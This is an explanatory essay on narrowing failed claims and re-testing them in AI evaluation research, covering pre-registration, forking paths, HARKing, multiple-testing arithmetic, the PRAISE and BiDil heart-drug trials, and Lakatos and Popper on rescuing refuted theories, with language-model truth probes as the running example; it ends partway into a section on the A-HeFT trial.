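# Narrowing a failed claim and testing it again in AI evaluation

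## What it means to narrow a failed claim, and what pre-registration is for

Researchers who evaluate AI systems make claims about what a model can do, how it behaves or what goes on inside it, and then test those claims on data. Some first publish a dated record of the claim, the data and the analysis they intend to use. This is called pre-registration, and it is meant to stop researchers from deciding what counts as success after seeing the results. It has long been required for clinical trials, and psychologists and economists adopted it after a series of failed replications. Vaccaro (2026) recounts in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that in a large 2015 replication project, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did.

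Claims that researchers state in advance often fail. A natural next step is to narrow the claim and test again. Narrowing a claim means replacing it with one that asserts less, or judging it by a different measure. If the new version fails too, the researcher can keep narrowing and testing until one passes. Even if the researcher does this honestly and openly, it is not obvious how far to trust the version that passes.

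### A truth probe that falls short

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer as the model processes the text. A probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers and guesses something about the text, for instance whether a statement is true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a simple kind, the linear probe:

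$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations for one statement, $\mu$ is the average of these activations over the training statements, and $w$ is the list of weights the probe learns from statements labelled true or false. $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability.

Suppose a researcher claims that such a probe tells true statements from false ones with over 90% accuracy on all topics. The researcher tests it on six topics. It does well on geography and poorly on chemistry, so the claim fails. There are three ways to narrow it:

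- **Lowering the bar.** The probe has over 80% accuracy on all topics.
- **Restricting the scope.** The probe has over 90% accuracy on geography.
- **Changing the measure.** The probe scores over 0.90 on all topics by AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it rates a random true statement above a random false one.

Each new claim brings a new null hypothesis, the statement that the claimed effect is absent, which the test tries to reject.

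| Claim | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Over 90% accuracy on all topics (the original) | Accuracy is 90% or lower on at least one topic |
| Over 80% accuracy on all topics | Accuracy is 80% or lower on at least one topic |
| Over 90% accuracy on geography | Accuracy on geography is 90% or lower |
| AUC over 0.90 on all topics | AUC is 0.90 or lower on at least one topic |

If the original claim is true, the 80% claim and the geography claim are also true, so both are weaker than the original. Changing the measure to AUC, however, can produce a claim about something different rather than a weaker claim. A probe that puts 90% of true statements above its cut-off and 90% of false ones below it can have an AUC as low as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because the ordering within each side of the cut-off may be completely wrong. A probe with a perfect AUC can also have 50% accuracy if its cut-off is in the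 wrong place.

Real probes give results much like those of this imaginary one. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated a 2023 experiment by Azaria and Mitchell, training a probe on five topics and testing it on the sixth. Reading the sixteenth layer of the model Llama 2, the probe reached 92% accuracy on cities, 88% on inventions, 87% on companies, 81% on scientific facts, 79% on animals and 70% on chemical elements. These figures would have refuted a claim of over 90% on every topic. A claim of over 80% on every topic would also have failed, because of animals and elements. The original claim would have held if restricted to cities, and a claim of "over 80% on average" would have held too, because the average is 83%. On a harder set of sentences written by a language model, the probe reading the last layer scored 64% by plain accuracy,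 73% by accuracy with a tuned cut-off, and 0.77 by AUC.

Claims about truth probes have also narrowed across the field. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that probes trained on number comparisons scored over 95% on statements about Spanish-English translation, which suggested a fairly general signal for truth. But *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that the published probes trained only on "larger than" statements scored 7% and 55% on "smaller than" statements in models of two sizes. Poulis and colleagues now find such probes reliable mainly when judging a statement requires recalling facts, and much less so when it takes several steps of reasoning. This looks like restriction of scope, which few would call cheating.

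### How to read a pass or a fail

Researchers usually judge the result of a test by its p-value. The American Statistical Association informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2017, *The ASA Statement on p values Context Process and Purpose*). The model is normally the null hypothesis plus some assumptions about the data.

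Suppose the geography claim is tested on 200 statements. If the probe's real accuracy is exactly 90%, it gets 180 right on average, but the count varies by chance. It gets 188 or more right about 3.2% of the time and 187 or more about 5.7% of the time. A score of 188 therefore has a p-value of 0.032. The significance level, conventionally 0.05, is the largest p-value the researcher will accept as a pass, so 188 passes and 187 does not.

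A false positive is a pass when the null hypothesis is true. The significance level caps how often this happens in a single test. Power is the chance of a pass when the claim is true, and it depends on how far the true value is above the bar. If the probe's real accuracy is 95%, it reaches 188 about 80% of the time. If its real accuracy is 92%, the claim is still true, but the probe reaches 188 only about 18% of the time.

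A test fails when its evidence does not reach the standard, which is much weaker than showing that the claim is false. For example, *Before the Choice* (2026) registered a claim that a probe could recover, from a model's activations, a state the model had not chosen. The probe scored near chance on 293 pairs of examples, and the paper closed the claim as "NOT MET". The information might not have been accessible in the activations, or the probe might have been unable to read information that was there. The paper set up a follow-up hypothesis to distinguish these explanations, and kept it separate from the failed claim by ruling out another attempt on the used test data.

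A p-value is also not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.032 does not mean there is a 3.2% chance that the probe's accuracy is 90% or lower. Wasserstein and Lazar also warn against basing a decision on the threshold alone, which matters in this example because one statement out of 200 separates a pass from a fail. Their point most relevant to narrowing is that drawing valid conclusions from p-values requires knowing at least how many analyses the researchers ran, which ones, and how they chose what to report.

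### Exploring, confirming and forking paths

Confirmatory research tests a claim that the researcher settled beforehand, while exploratory research searches data for claims worth testing. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, call these prediction and postdiction and insist that science needs both. It is a mistake to find a pattern in some data and then present the same data as a test of it. Researchers can do this innocently, because people who have seen a result tend to believe they would have predicted it.

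Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed how much such freedom can distort results. They played songs to 20 students and got an impossible result, that hearing the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth (p = 0.040). The data were real, but the result came from researcher degrees of freedom, their term for the choices in a study that a researcher can settle after seeing how they turn out. They also simulated thousands of experiments with no real effect. Freedom to choose between two related measures, or to average them, raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. Freedom to drop one of three experimental conditions raised it to 12.6%. These two freedoms correspond fairly closely to changing the measure and restricting the scope. Four kinds of freedom together raised the rate to 61%.

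Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher who runs only one analysis can have the same problem as one who tries many. They write $y$ for the data, $T$ for the test and $\varphi$ for all the choices that go into it, such as which cases to exclude and which comparison to make. If the researcher fixes the choices in advance, the test is $T(y;\varphi)$. Running many versions and reporting the best is fishing. The intermediate case is $T(y;\varphi(y))$, where the researcher runs one test but the choices depend on the data, so other data would have led to a different test.

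In the probe example, the researcher sees that geography scored best of six topics, then runs one test, on the same results, of whether accuracy on geography exceeds 90%. The score is 188 and the p-value is 0.032. But if chemistry had scored best, the researcher would have tested chemistry instead, and could have explained the choice just as plausibly, by the number of chemistry textbooks the model had read. The p-value is correct only if the researcher would have tested geography whatever the data showed. If real accuracy were exactly 90% on all six topics and their scores varied independently, the chance that at least one would reach 188 is about 18%.

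Gelman and Loken argue that a researcher's p-value depends on how they would have analysed data that never occurred, so anyone who relies on it has to care about those analyses too. They concede that it may seem unfair to criticise people for analyses they never ran. Some researchers might reply that their analysis followed the data because a paper should report what they found. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this, but they point out that these researchers can then no longer use the p-value as evidence. They do not regard letting the data guide the analysis as misconduct. They came to regret the word "fishing" because it suggests intent, and they call it good scientific practice to refine a hypothesis in light of the data.

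Where new data are easy to get, they recommend following an exploratory study with a pre-registered repeat. Nosek and two co-authors did this with an experiment on political attitudes and perception. Their first result was large and statistically significant, and they estimated that a repeat would have over 99% power. The repeat gave a p-value of 0.59.

Experiments on AI models give researchers more choices than most experiments do, and trying each option costs less. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have reported almost any conclusion by choosing which combination to run, with each run taking seconds and costing pennies.

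### What pre-registration fixes and what it leaves open

In pre-registration, a researcher commits to the analysis choices for a single test before the results exist, so the results cannot influence them. In Gelman and Loken's notation, this turns $\varphi(y)$ back into $\varphi$, and the p-value recovers its ordinary meaning. Outsiders can also check the published analysis against the pre-registration.

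Pre-registration limits researchers' freedom only as far as the plan is specific. A registration that promises to test whether the probe "works" leaves nearly everything open. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* compared 53 registrations written on a structured form with 53 written on a looser one. The structured form restricted researchers' freedom better, but neither removed all of it. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* makes a more basic objection, that valid statistical inference does not require pre-registration. That seems right, since a researcher who did fix the analysis in advance has a sound p-value whether or not anyone recorded the plan. But the record matters mostly to everyone else, who would otherwise have to take the researcher's word for it.

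The larger gap is that a registration constrains one test, not the series of tests it belongs to. Nosek and colleagues imagine a scientist, Brandon, who registers every experiment and gets a positive result about once in 20 tries. He registers each experiment properly, but luck alone would produce that success rate at the 5% level. Their remedy is to report all 20 outcomes, so that readers can see that the one success is probably luck, and then to repeat the experiment if the success still looks interesting. They also note that a researcher could register a list of rules for excluding data and a plan to stop at the first rule that gives a p-value below 0.05. Anyone reading the plan could spot the trick, but the p-value would be invalid.

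In narrowing, each failure leads to the next claim, whereas Brandon's experiments may be largely unrelated. After a first claim $C_0$ fails, the researcher studies the failure, uses it to choose $C_1$, registers $C_1$ and tests it at the 5% level, and continues this way until some $C_k$ passes. If the tests reuse the same data, the forking-paths problem returns in full, because those data helped to choose the claim. If every test uses fresh data, meaning data that played no part in choosing the claim, each test taken alone keeps its 5% guarantee. The remaining question is whether, and by how much, the pass for $C_k$ is worse than it would have been if $C_k$ had been the first and only claim.

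One view is that a narrowed claim deserves less trust, because each narrowing gives it another chance to pass by luck. Another is that researchers learn by narrowing, since a failure shows where the old claim went wrong and they can use that in the new one. A third is that narrowing is sound if the researcher offsets the extra chance of passing by luck, for example with a stricter standard or a limit on attempts. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) sets such a limit by allowing only one fresh test of a hypothesis suggested by earlier results.

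## The view that each narrowing is another chance to pass by luck

On the strict view, a researcher who keeps narrowing a false claim and testing it again at the 5% level has another 5% chance of passing each time, however good the reasons for each change.

### How the chance grows with the number of tests

Suppose a researcher tests $k$ claims, all of them false, and each test has a 5% chance of passing by luck. Each test then fails, as it should, with probability 0.95. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the chances of another, all $k$ fail with probability $0.95^k$. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

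$$P(\text{at least one pass}) = 1 - (1 - 0.05)^k$$

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 20 | 64% |

A researcher who narrows a claim stops at the first pass instead of running all $k$ tests, but this doesn't change the figures. With no limit on the number of tests, a pass is certain eventually and takes 20 tests on average.

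Suppose the truth probe's real accuracy is exactly 90% on each of ten topics, so that "over 90%" is false for all of them. The researcher tests it on 200 new statements about geography, then 200 about history, and so on until a topic passes. If each test had exactly a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of getting one somewhere in the ten topics would be 40%. Here it is 28%, because with a pass mark of 188, each topic has only a 3.2% chance of passing.

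These figures apply to claims that are only just false. If the probe's real accuracy were 88% on every topic, a score of 188 would be much rarer, and ten topics would produce a false pass only 3.5% of the time. But many null hypotheses state that there is no effect at all, and for those a false claim always has the full 5% chance of passing.

### Why separate registrations do not help

Suppose the researcher registers all ten topic tests separately, sees nine fail, and publishes only the tenth. As with Brandon's one success in 20, the tenth test is sound on its own, but a reader who does not know about the other nine will trust it too much.

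Suppose the ten claims are either all true or all false, and each test has 80% power. In a single planned test, a pass is 16 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (80% against 5%). At least one pass in ten tests is only about 2.5 times as likely if the claims are true, because it is almost certain in that case but still 40% likely if they are false. If the reader also learns that the other nine tests failed, the evidence favors the claims being false, because nine failures and one pass are far more likely if all ten are false than if all ten are true.

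Psychologists call a related practice HARKing. Kerr (1998), in *HARKing (Hypothesizing After the Results are Known)*, defined it as presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as if the researcher had held it beforehand. Rubin (2017), in *When Does HARKing Hurt?*, divides its forms into those that add a hypothesis that fits the results and those that leave out one that failed. In six surveys Rubin collected, 27% to 58% of researchers admitted to some form of HARKing at least once.

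A researcher who registers a narrowed claim before testing it on fresh data has not added a hypothesis after the fact. But if they report only the version that passed, they omit the ones that failed. Rubin, who is more tolerant of HARKing than most and argues that some of it does no harm, still considers it harmful to omit a failed hypothesis that is related to the paper's conclusions. Earlier versions of a narrowed claim are nearly always related in this way. Kerr left open whether HARKing does more harm than good, though he suggested ways to deter it.

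### When the tests overlap

The formula assumes independent tests, but researchers often judge several versions of a claim on the same data, so the results tend to be correlated. If two tests always agree, the second adds no chance of a false pass, and the total stays at 5%. If they agree only some of the time, the total is usually between 5% and the figure for independent tests, but it can be higher. If no two tests could ever pass by luck together, their chances would add up, and ten tests would have a 50% chance of a false pass, which is the maximum for ten tests at the 5% level.

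Simulations by Simmons and colleagues show how this works with realistic choices. The basic experiment had two conditions with 20 people in each, and a result counted as a false positive if at least one of the permitted analyses gave a p-value below 0.05.

| What the researcher may do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Use either of two measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per condition if the first test fails | 7.7% |
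| Adjust for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop one, or keep all three | 12.6% |
| The first two combined | 14.4% |
| The first three combined | 30.9% |
| All four combined | 60.7% |

The first row involves three tests, which would have given a false-positive rate of 14.3% if they had been independent. The actual rate is lower because the two measures were correlated at 0.5 and the average depends on both. All four freedoms together give about the same false-positive rate as 18 independent tests. A stricter significance level of 1% reduced the combined rate only to 21.5%.

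Researchers can also get extra chances without changing the claim, by collecting more data until it passes. In another simulation, a researcher started with 10 people per condition and tested again after adding each person per condition, up to 50. This produced a false positive 22% of the time. Someone who keeps adding questions to an AI evaluation until the p-value drops below 0.05 is doing the same thing.

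Simmons and colleagues used several of these freedoms in their experiment with the Beatles song. They tested 34 students with three songs but left one song out of the first report. They checked the results after roughly every ten students. They also asked the students about a dozen other things, including their political orientation and the square root of 100, and chose to adjust for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, the p-value was 0.33 instead of 0.040.

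Fresh data make the p-value of each test valid again, but the tests no longer share data, so luck in one has no bearing on luck in the next. The formula therefore applies in full, even to claims that are almost identical. It also applies when each failure shapes the next claim, as long as every test of a false claim has a 5% chance of passing regardless of earlier results.

### Why a version that passes looks better than it is

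Choosing a claim because it passed also tends to exaggerate the effect. In the probe example, the pass mark of 188 out of 200 is 94%, so every topic that passes has a measured accuracy of at least 94%, whatever its real accuracy.

| Real accuracy | Chance of passing | Average score among passes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.2% | 94.5% |
| 92% | 18% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 80% | 95.6% |

In the middle row the claim of "over 90%" is true, so the pass is not a false positive. But the average passing score is 4.7 points above the bar, while the real accuracy is 2 points above it. This exaggeration is large when the test has low power and small when it has high power, because then nearly every result passes and there is little selection. The three average passing scores are so close together that a reader who sees only a passing score can hardly tell a probe that is 90% accurate from one that is 95% accurate.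 Running the same test again on new statements, and reporting the result whether or not it passes, removes the exaggeration.

How much this matters depends on what the researcher is choosing among. Murphy and Aguinis (2017), in *HARKing*, simulated a literature in which some researchers report the largest of several correlations. The true correlation averaged 0.20. In one of the worst scenarios, 80% of studies reported the largest of ten results, each from 100 people. The average reported correlation was 0.32 when all ten results estimated the same relationship, as when a researcher tries different measures of the same thing, and 0.42 when they estimated relationships that differed widely in strength.

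Murphy and Aguinis conclude that choosing among measures of one relationship usually causes only a small bias, while choosing among different relationships can cause a large one. But they measure bias from the overall average of 0.20, and a researcher who picks the largest of ten different correlations will tend to pick one that really is stronger than average. In the scenario that gave 0.42, about two-thirds of the increase comes from this real difference. Similarly, when a claim is narrowed to the topic with the best score, the probe probably really is better than average on that topic, though not by as much as the score suggests.

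### The PRAISE heart-failure trials

In the PRAISE trials, a well-known case from medicine, researchers narrowed a claim and then tested it properly. In the first trial, published in 1996, they randomly assigned 1,153 patients with severe heart failure to amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, or to a placebo. The main outcome, death or a hospital stay for a major cardiovascular event, occurred in 39% of patients on amlodipine and 42% of those on placebo, a difference that luck could easily produce (p = 0.31).

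The results looked very different when the investigators split the patients by the cause of their heart failure. Milton Packer, who led both trials, gives the figures in *Experience With the Reliability of Subgroup Analyses*. Among the 732 patients whose heart failure came from coronary artery disease, the drug made no difference to deaths. Among the other 421, called nonischemic patients, the death rate was 46% lower with the drug (hazard ratio 0.54, p < 0.001).

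This subgroup result was much better supported than most. The investigators had planned the comparison in advance and had balanced the random assignment within each group. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.004). They also had a biological explanation, that spasms in the small vessels of the heart were harming the nonischemic patients and that amlodipine would prevent the spasms. Packer now gives this explanation little weight, remarking that "Physicians can always think of a mechanism."

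The investigators then ran a new trial, PRAISE-2, only in nonischemic patients, with the same protocol, dose and definition of the disease. *Effect of amlodipine on the survival of patients* (2013) reports the outcome for 1,654 patients followed for a median of 33 months. There were 278 deaths on amlodipine and 262 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.29), so the apparent benefit had disappeared. Even when the investigators combined the nonischemic patients from both trials, the hazard ratio was 0.97, and that figure probably overstates the drug's benefit because it includes the data that first suggested the claim.

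PRAISE supports the strict view's demand for a new test. What went wrong may be that researchers examine subgroups in a great many trials and follow up the most striking results. The number of tests within the first trial does not explain it, because ten independent comparisons would produce a p-value below 0.001 by luck only about 1% of the time. Packer, who has led more than 20 trials, says that subgroup effects in heart failure are rarely replicated. But he analyzes only this case in his slides, so they do not establish how rare replication is.

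The investigators presented the failed re-test in 2000 but did not publish it until 2013 (CardioExchange, *Faint PRAISE*, 2013). For 13 years, a doctor searching the journals could find the promising subgroup result but not the full report of the trial that contradicted it. Packer told CardioExchange that he had "no excuse" for the delay.

More recently, V-Wave, a company owned by Johnson & Johnson, tested a heart implant called the Ventura shunt in a trial that missed its main goal. According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary* (2025), the company then sought US approval for a narrower group, patients whose hearts pump out 40% or less of the blood in the main chamber with each beat. It relied on results for a subgroup of the failed trial rather than on a second trial. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA panel rejects J&J heart device* reports that the regulator's advisers unanimously rejected the device's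 efficacy.

### The strict rule and its main weakness

On the strict view, a researcher who narrows a failed claim should test the new version on fresh data, register it before those data exist, and disclose every earlier version that failed. Simmons and colleagues add that a repeat should keep the same design and analysis. They warn against "conceptual" replications, which test the same general idea with different measures or conditions, because these let researchers make a new set of choices each time. The final test of a narrowed claim must therefore use exactly the version that the earlier results suggested.

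In AI research, the disclosure would have to cover informal attempts too. Vaccaro proposes a registration template in which researchers report how many prompt versions they tried, which models they tested during development, and whether early results influenced the hypothesis. Vaccaro points out that researchers who tried fifteen prompts may have chosen the registered one because it gave the expected result, but does not regard trying that many as misconduct.

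The main objection to the rule is that it does not reduce the number of chances to pass by luck. Suppose PRAISE-2 had failed and the investigators had then narrowed the claim to nonischemic women, then to nonischemic women under 60, and so on. Even with a new trial, a new registration and full disclosure each time, ten trials of a useless drug would have a 40% chance of producing at least one pass. Readers would know about the earlier failures, but they would have to decide how much to discount the result. Limiting the total risk requires a further safeguard, such as a tougher standard for each test or a cap on the number of tests, and the need is greater when AI agents can easily run hundreds of them.

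One simple option is to require any version that passes to pass again, unchanged, on another fresh sample. A false claim then has a 0.25% chance of passing both tests, and the chance that at least one of ten false claims gets through drops from 40% to about 2.5%. But more true claims also fail, because if each test has 80% power, a true claim passes both only 64% of the time.

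## The view that narrowing failed claims is how research learns

The 40% chance of a false pass in ten tests applies only if all ten claims are false. People who defend narrowing think that condition doesn't fit research, because a researcher who studies why a claim failed should learn from the failure, and the next claim should be more likely to be true than the last.

This can make a large difference. Suppose again that a false claim has a 5% chance of passing and a true one an 80% chance. If one in ten of the claims that researchers test is true, 64% of the claims that pass are true. If studying failures raises the share of true claims to a half, 94% of the passes are true. If researchers are guessing and only one claim in a hundred is true, 14% of the passes are true. This calculation doesn't include the number of earlier failures, although those failures should affect how plausible the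 new claim looked before its test. How much to trust a pass therefore depends largely on whether narrowing produces better claims, and on how an outsider could tell.

### Euler's formula and its exceptions

The best-known study of narrowing comes from mathematics. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, imagined a class discussing Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces:

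$$V - E + F = 2$$

Here $V$ is the number of corners, $E$ the number of edges and $F$ the number of faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof in three steps. The first is to imagine the surface is rubber, cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. Because one face has gone, the total should now be 1. The second is to draw diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. The third is to remove the triangles one at a time until only one remains. This also leaves the total unchanged, and for the last triangle it is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

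The pupils then find counterexamples. A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 4, and a picture frame gives 0. The pupils respond as real mathematicians did, mostly in the nineteenth century, and Lakatos documents the historical cases.

One pupil responds to each counterexample by redefining "polyhedron" to exclude it, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. Another pupil sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything that obeys the formula, so that no counterexample would be possible.

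Exception-barring is more honest, because it accepts the counterexample and restricts the formula to exclude it. In *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, Lakatos has a pupil, Beta, exclude solids with cavities and tunnels, then another kind of exception, and finally retreat to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. The teacher prefers this to monster-barring but points out that there may still be exceptions among the convex solids, and Beta may have retreated too far. For example, an L-shaped block is not convex but still fits the formula, since 12 vertices − 18 edges + 8 faces = 2. Beta also chose the boundary without needing to know which step of the proof had failed.

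Lakatos's teacher prefers to find the faulty step and turn it into a condition, a method he calls lemma-incorporation. Nobody can stretch a picture frame flat after removing a face, so the first step fails, and the teacher restricts the formula to solids that pass it. This version fails too, because a small cube sitting on a larger one passes the first step but gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. A single diagonal across the ring-shaped face around the small cube does not split that face in two, so the teacher adds a second condition, that a diagonal must always split a face in two. The formula now covers the L-shaped block again, and the class knows why it fails for the exceptions.

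The researcher whose truth probe failed on chemistry could respond in any of these three ways. Deciding that the chemistry statements were never proper factual statements would be monster-barring. Restricting the claim to geography would be exception-barring. The equivalent of the teacher's method would be to find out why the probe failed on chemistry and build that into the claim.

The analogy is limited because a picture frame gives 0 every time someone counts, whereas a probe's bad score on chemistry might be partly luck. The PRAISE investigators had an explanation for why amlodipine seemed to help only some patients, but the next trial found no benefit in those patients.

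### What a narrower claim gives up

Karl Popper, the philosopher who made refutability the mark of a scientific theory, was more suspicious of rescuing failed theories. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he calls the possible observations that would contradict a theory its potential falsifiers, and notes that a theory's assertions are only about these. Popper (1957) wrote in *Science*, "The more a theory forbids, the better it is."

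We can measure how much narrowing weakens a claim by looking at which results the claim no longer rules out. The original probe claim rules out an accuracy of 90% or lower on any of six topics. The geography claim rules this out on only one topic, so it allows low accuracy on the other five. Lowering the threshold to 80% allows accuracies above 80% and up to 90%, which the original claim ruled out. A change of measure may not clearly weaken the claim in this sense, because the accuracy and AUC claims rule out different results.

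Popper allowed researchers to revise a theory after a failure, provided that any added hypothesis made the theory more testable and that they judged the revised theory as a new one. He banned saving a theory by ad hoc assumptions, quiet changes of definition or unsupported doubts about the experimenter. His example of a good addition is Pauli's exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons in an atom from being in the same state. His example of a bad one is the hypothesis that objects shrink in their direction of motion, which physicists introduced to explain why an experiment had failed to detect the Earth's movement through space. He thought this hypothesis had no testable consequences of its own, though he later conceded that it did.

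Popper also wanted researchers to state in advance which results would count as a refutation, which is close to what pre-registration does. His ban is on rescuing a refuted claim, so it doesn't apply to a researcher who openly gives up the claim about all topics and proposes one about geography. But the new claim is less risky, so passing its test is a smaller achievement.

In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) judged series of theories rather than single theories. A series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts more than the last, and empirically progressive if some of the extra predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. This standard gives narrowing only limited support, since it forbids content-decreasing moves, among which Lakatos lists both monster-barring and exception-barring. In one respect he is more lenient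 than Popper, because he would tolerate a theory that "all bodies are Newtonian except for seventeen anomalous ones", provided that physicists treat the seventeen as real problems and the theory explains some earlier anomalies.

One of Lakatos's examples shows how hard it can be to tell which kind of change is happening. In the early nineteenth century, William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. But chemists measured chlorine's at 35.5. Prout's defenders could reply that the chlorine was impure, which looks like a bad excuse because chemists had purified it by every method they had. Yet the reply implied that some new method would separate chlorine into parts with whole-number weights. Around 1920 Francis Aston did roughly that, finding two kinds of chlorine atom with weights close to 35 and 37.

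Prout's defenders had to wait about a century for his hypothesis to recover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos accepted that a degenerating series of theories can recover, so a verdict on it is rarely final. Leaving the verdict open is reasonable in the history of chemistry, but it does little to help someone who must decide this month whether to rely on a probe.

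### Severe tests and unused data

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues that a single result supports a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that it would probably have failed if it were false. When the truth probe passes a test, the severity is the probability that it would have scored worse if the claim were only just false. Suppose the probe gets 188 out of 200 new geography statements right.

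| Claim about accuracy on geography | Chance of a score below 188 if the claim is only just false |
|---|---|
| Over 90% | 97% |
| Over 92% | 82% |
| Over 95% | 20% |

So the score of 188, or 94%, is good evidence for "over 90%" but poor evidence for "over 95%". These figures assume that the claim was tested on fresh data. If the researcher instead picked geography because it scored best of six topics, and used those same scores as the test, the severity for "over 90%" would drop from 97% to 82%, because there is an 18% chance that at least one of the six would reach 188 by luck.

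Mayo thinks that some searches can strengthen a result. She and the statistician David Cox contrast hunting for statistically significant results with searching a DNA database for a match to a crime sample. Someone certainly left the sample, and each person the search rules out makes the match more convincing. Narrowing a claim is like the DNA search if the researcher already knows that there is a real effect and is looking for its boundary, but it is like hunting for significance if there may be no effect at all.

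John Worrall, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, asks instead whether the researcher used the data to build the claim. Under his condition, called use-novelty, data support a theory in the full sense only if nobody used them to construct it. For example, a physicist can use the spacing of light and dark bands in an experiment to calculate the wavelength of a light source. The bands are excellent evidence for that wavelength if we accept the wave theory of light, but they are not evidence for the theory itself, because the physicist would have fitted some wavelength to whatever spacing appeared.

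On this view, data can support a claim even if they were known first, as long as the claim was not adjusted to fit them. Astronomers had known about the oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein explained it, but it still supports general relativity because he did not adjust the theory to fit it. A dated registration is therefore useful mainly as proof that the researcher could not have used the data to shape the claim.

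Mayo thinks use-novelty is too strict as a general rule. A teacher who calculates a class's average exam score has used the scores to construct a claim about that average, and the scores support the claim as well as any data could. This seems right, but it does little to justify narrowing. The probe's old geography scores fully support a claim about how it did on those 200 statements. But a claim about geography statements in general goes beyond those 200, and for that claim the researcher's choice of geography does matter.

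### Critics of pre-registration

In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi and colleagues reject the arguments that preregistration solves statistical problems such as the family-wise error rate (the chance of at least one false positive among all the claims tested) and that it encourages researchers to think harder about their theories. They reply that a test is only as informative as the match between its statistical model and the theory, and that preregistering a weak theory does not improve it. The Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science needs theory development before preregistration* similarly argues for exploring possible explanations before preregistering.

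Gelman agrees with this criticism in *the value or lack of value of preregistration* (2020). He quotes the psychologist Gregory Francis, who asks what success would show if a researcher had chosen the predictions by flipping coins. Gelman's example is a pre-registered study of whether seeing inequality affects people's willingness to support redistribution in public. Noise could explain the result, which went in the opposite direction to the prediction, but the study still offered it as real-world evidence.

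Defenders of pre-registration can accept nearly all of this. In *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, Nosek and colleagues (2019) say that pre-registration separates planned from unplanned research and reduces flexibility that researchers would not otherwise notice. They do not say in their summary that it makes a theory good. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, in a response to Szollosi and colleagues, grants that applied behavioural research is only as good as its theories. Gelman's example partly works against him, because the registration let readers see that the prediction had failed.

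Szollosi and colleagues also make a bolder argument, which Lakens (2025) quotes in lecture slides, that "theories, not random selection, dictate what comparisons are necessary", so the statistical problems become irrelevant. This argument fits a first claim better than a narrowed one. If the researcher had chosen geography because of a theory, they would presumably have started with it, but the bad score on chemistry prompted the change.

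Rubin's objection concerns the number of tests. In *When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing* (2021), he distinguishes the claim that at least one of several effects is real from a claim about one particular effect. With ten false claims, the chance that at least one passes is 40%, but the chance that the geography claim passes is still 5%. According to Rubin, a researcher who concludes only that the probe works on geography has no reason to use a stricter standard because the probe was also tested on history or biology.

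Defenders of the strict view reply that readers hear about the geography claim only because it passed, so they face the 40% risk. Rubin is right about readers who would have seen the geography result either way and have no reason to think the earlier failures bear on it. But successive versions of a narrowed claim usually have a lot in common, so the earlier failures count against the one that passes.

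Devezer and colleagues argue in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* that even reusing data need not invalidate a test, provided that the analysis accounts for how the researcher first used the data. In the probe example, a researcher who picks the best of six topics can report a p-value of 0.18 for the best score instead of 0.032 for geography alone, and the result is valid without any registration or new data. A defender of the strict view would reply that this correction requires a known rule for choosing the claim, while a test on fresh data does not. "Take the highest score" is such a rule, but a researcher who read through the errors, thought about them for a week and settled on geography usually can't say what they would have chosen if the errors had been different.

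### The A-HeFT trial

Narrowing worked for BiDil, a pill that combines two older heart drugs, isosorbide dinitrate and hydralazine. A 1980s trial, V-HeFT I, compared the combination with a placebo in men with heart failure. Fewer men died on the combination, but the difference over the whole trial was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). In 1997 the US regulator, the FDA, declined to approve the pill. Researchers then reanalyzed the trial data and found that the benefit was concentrated in black patients (p = 0.04).

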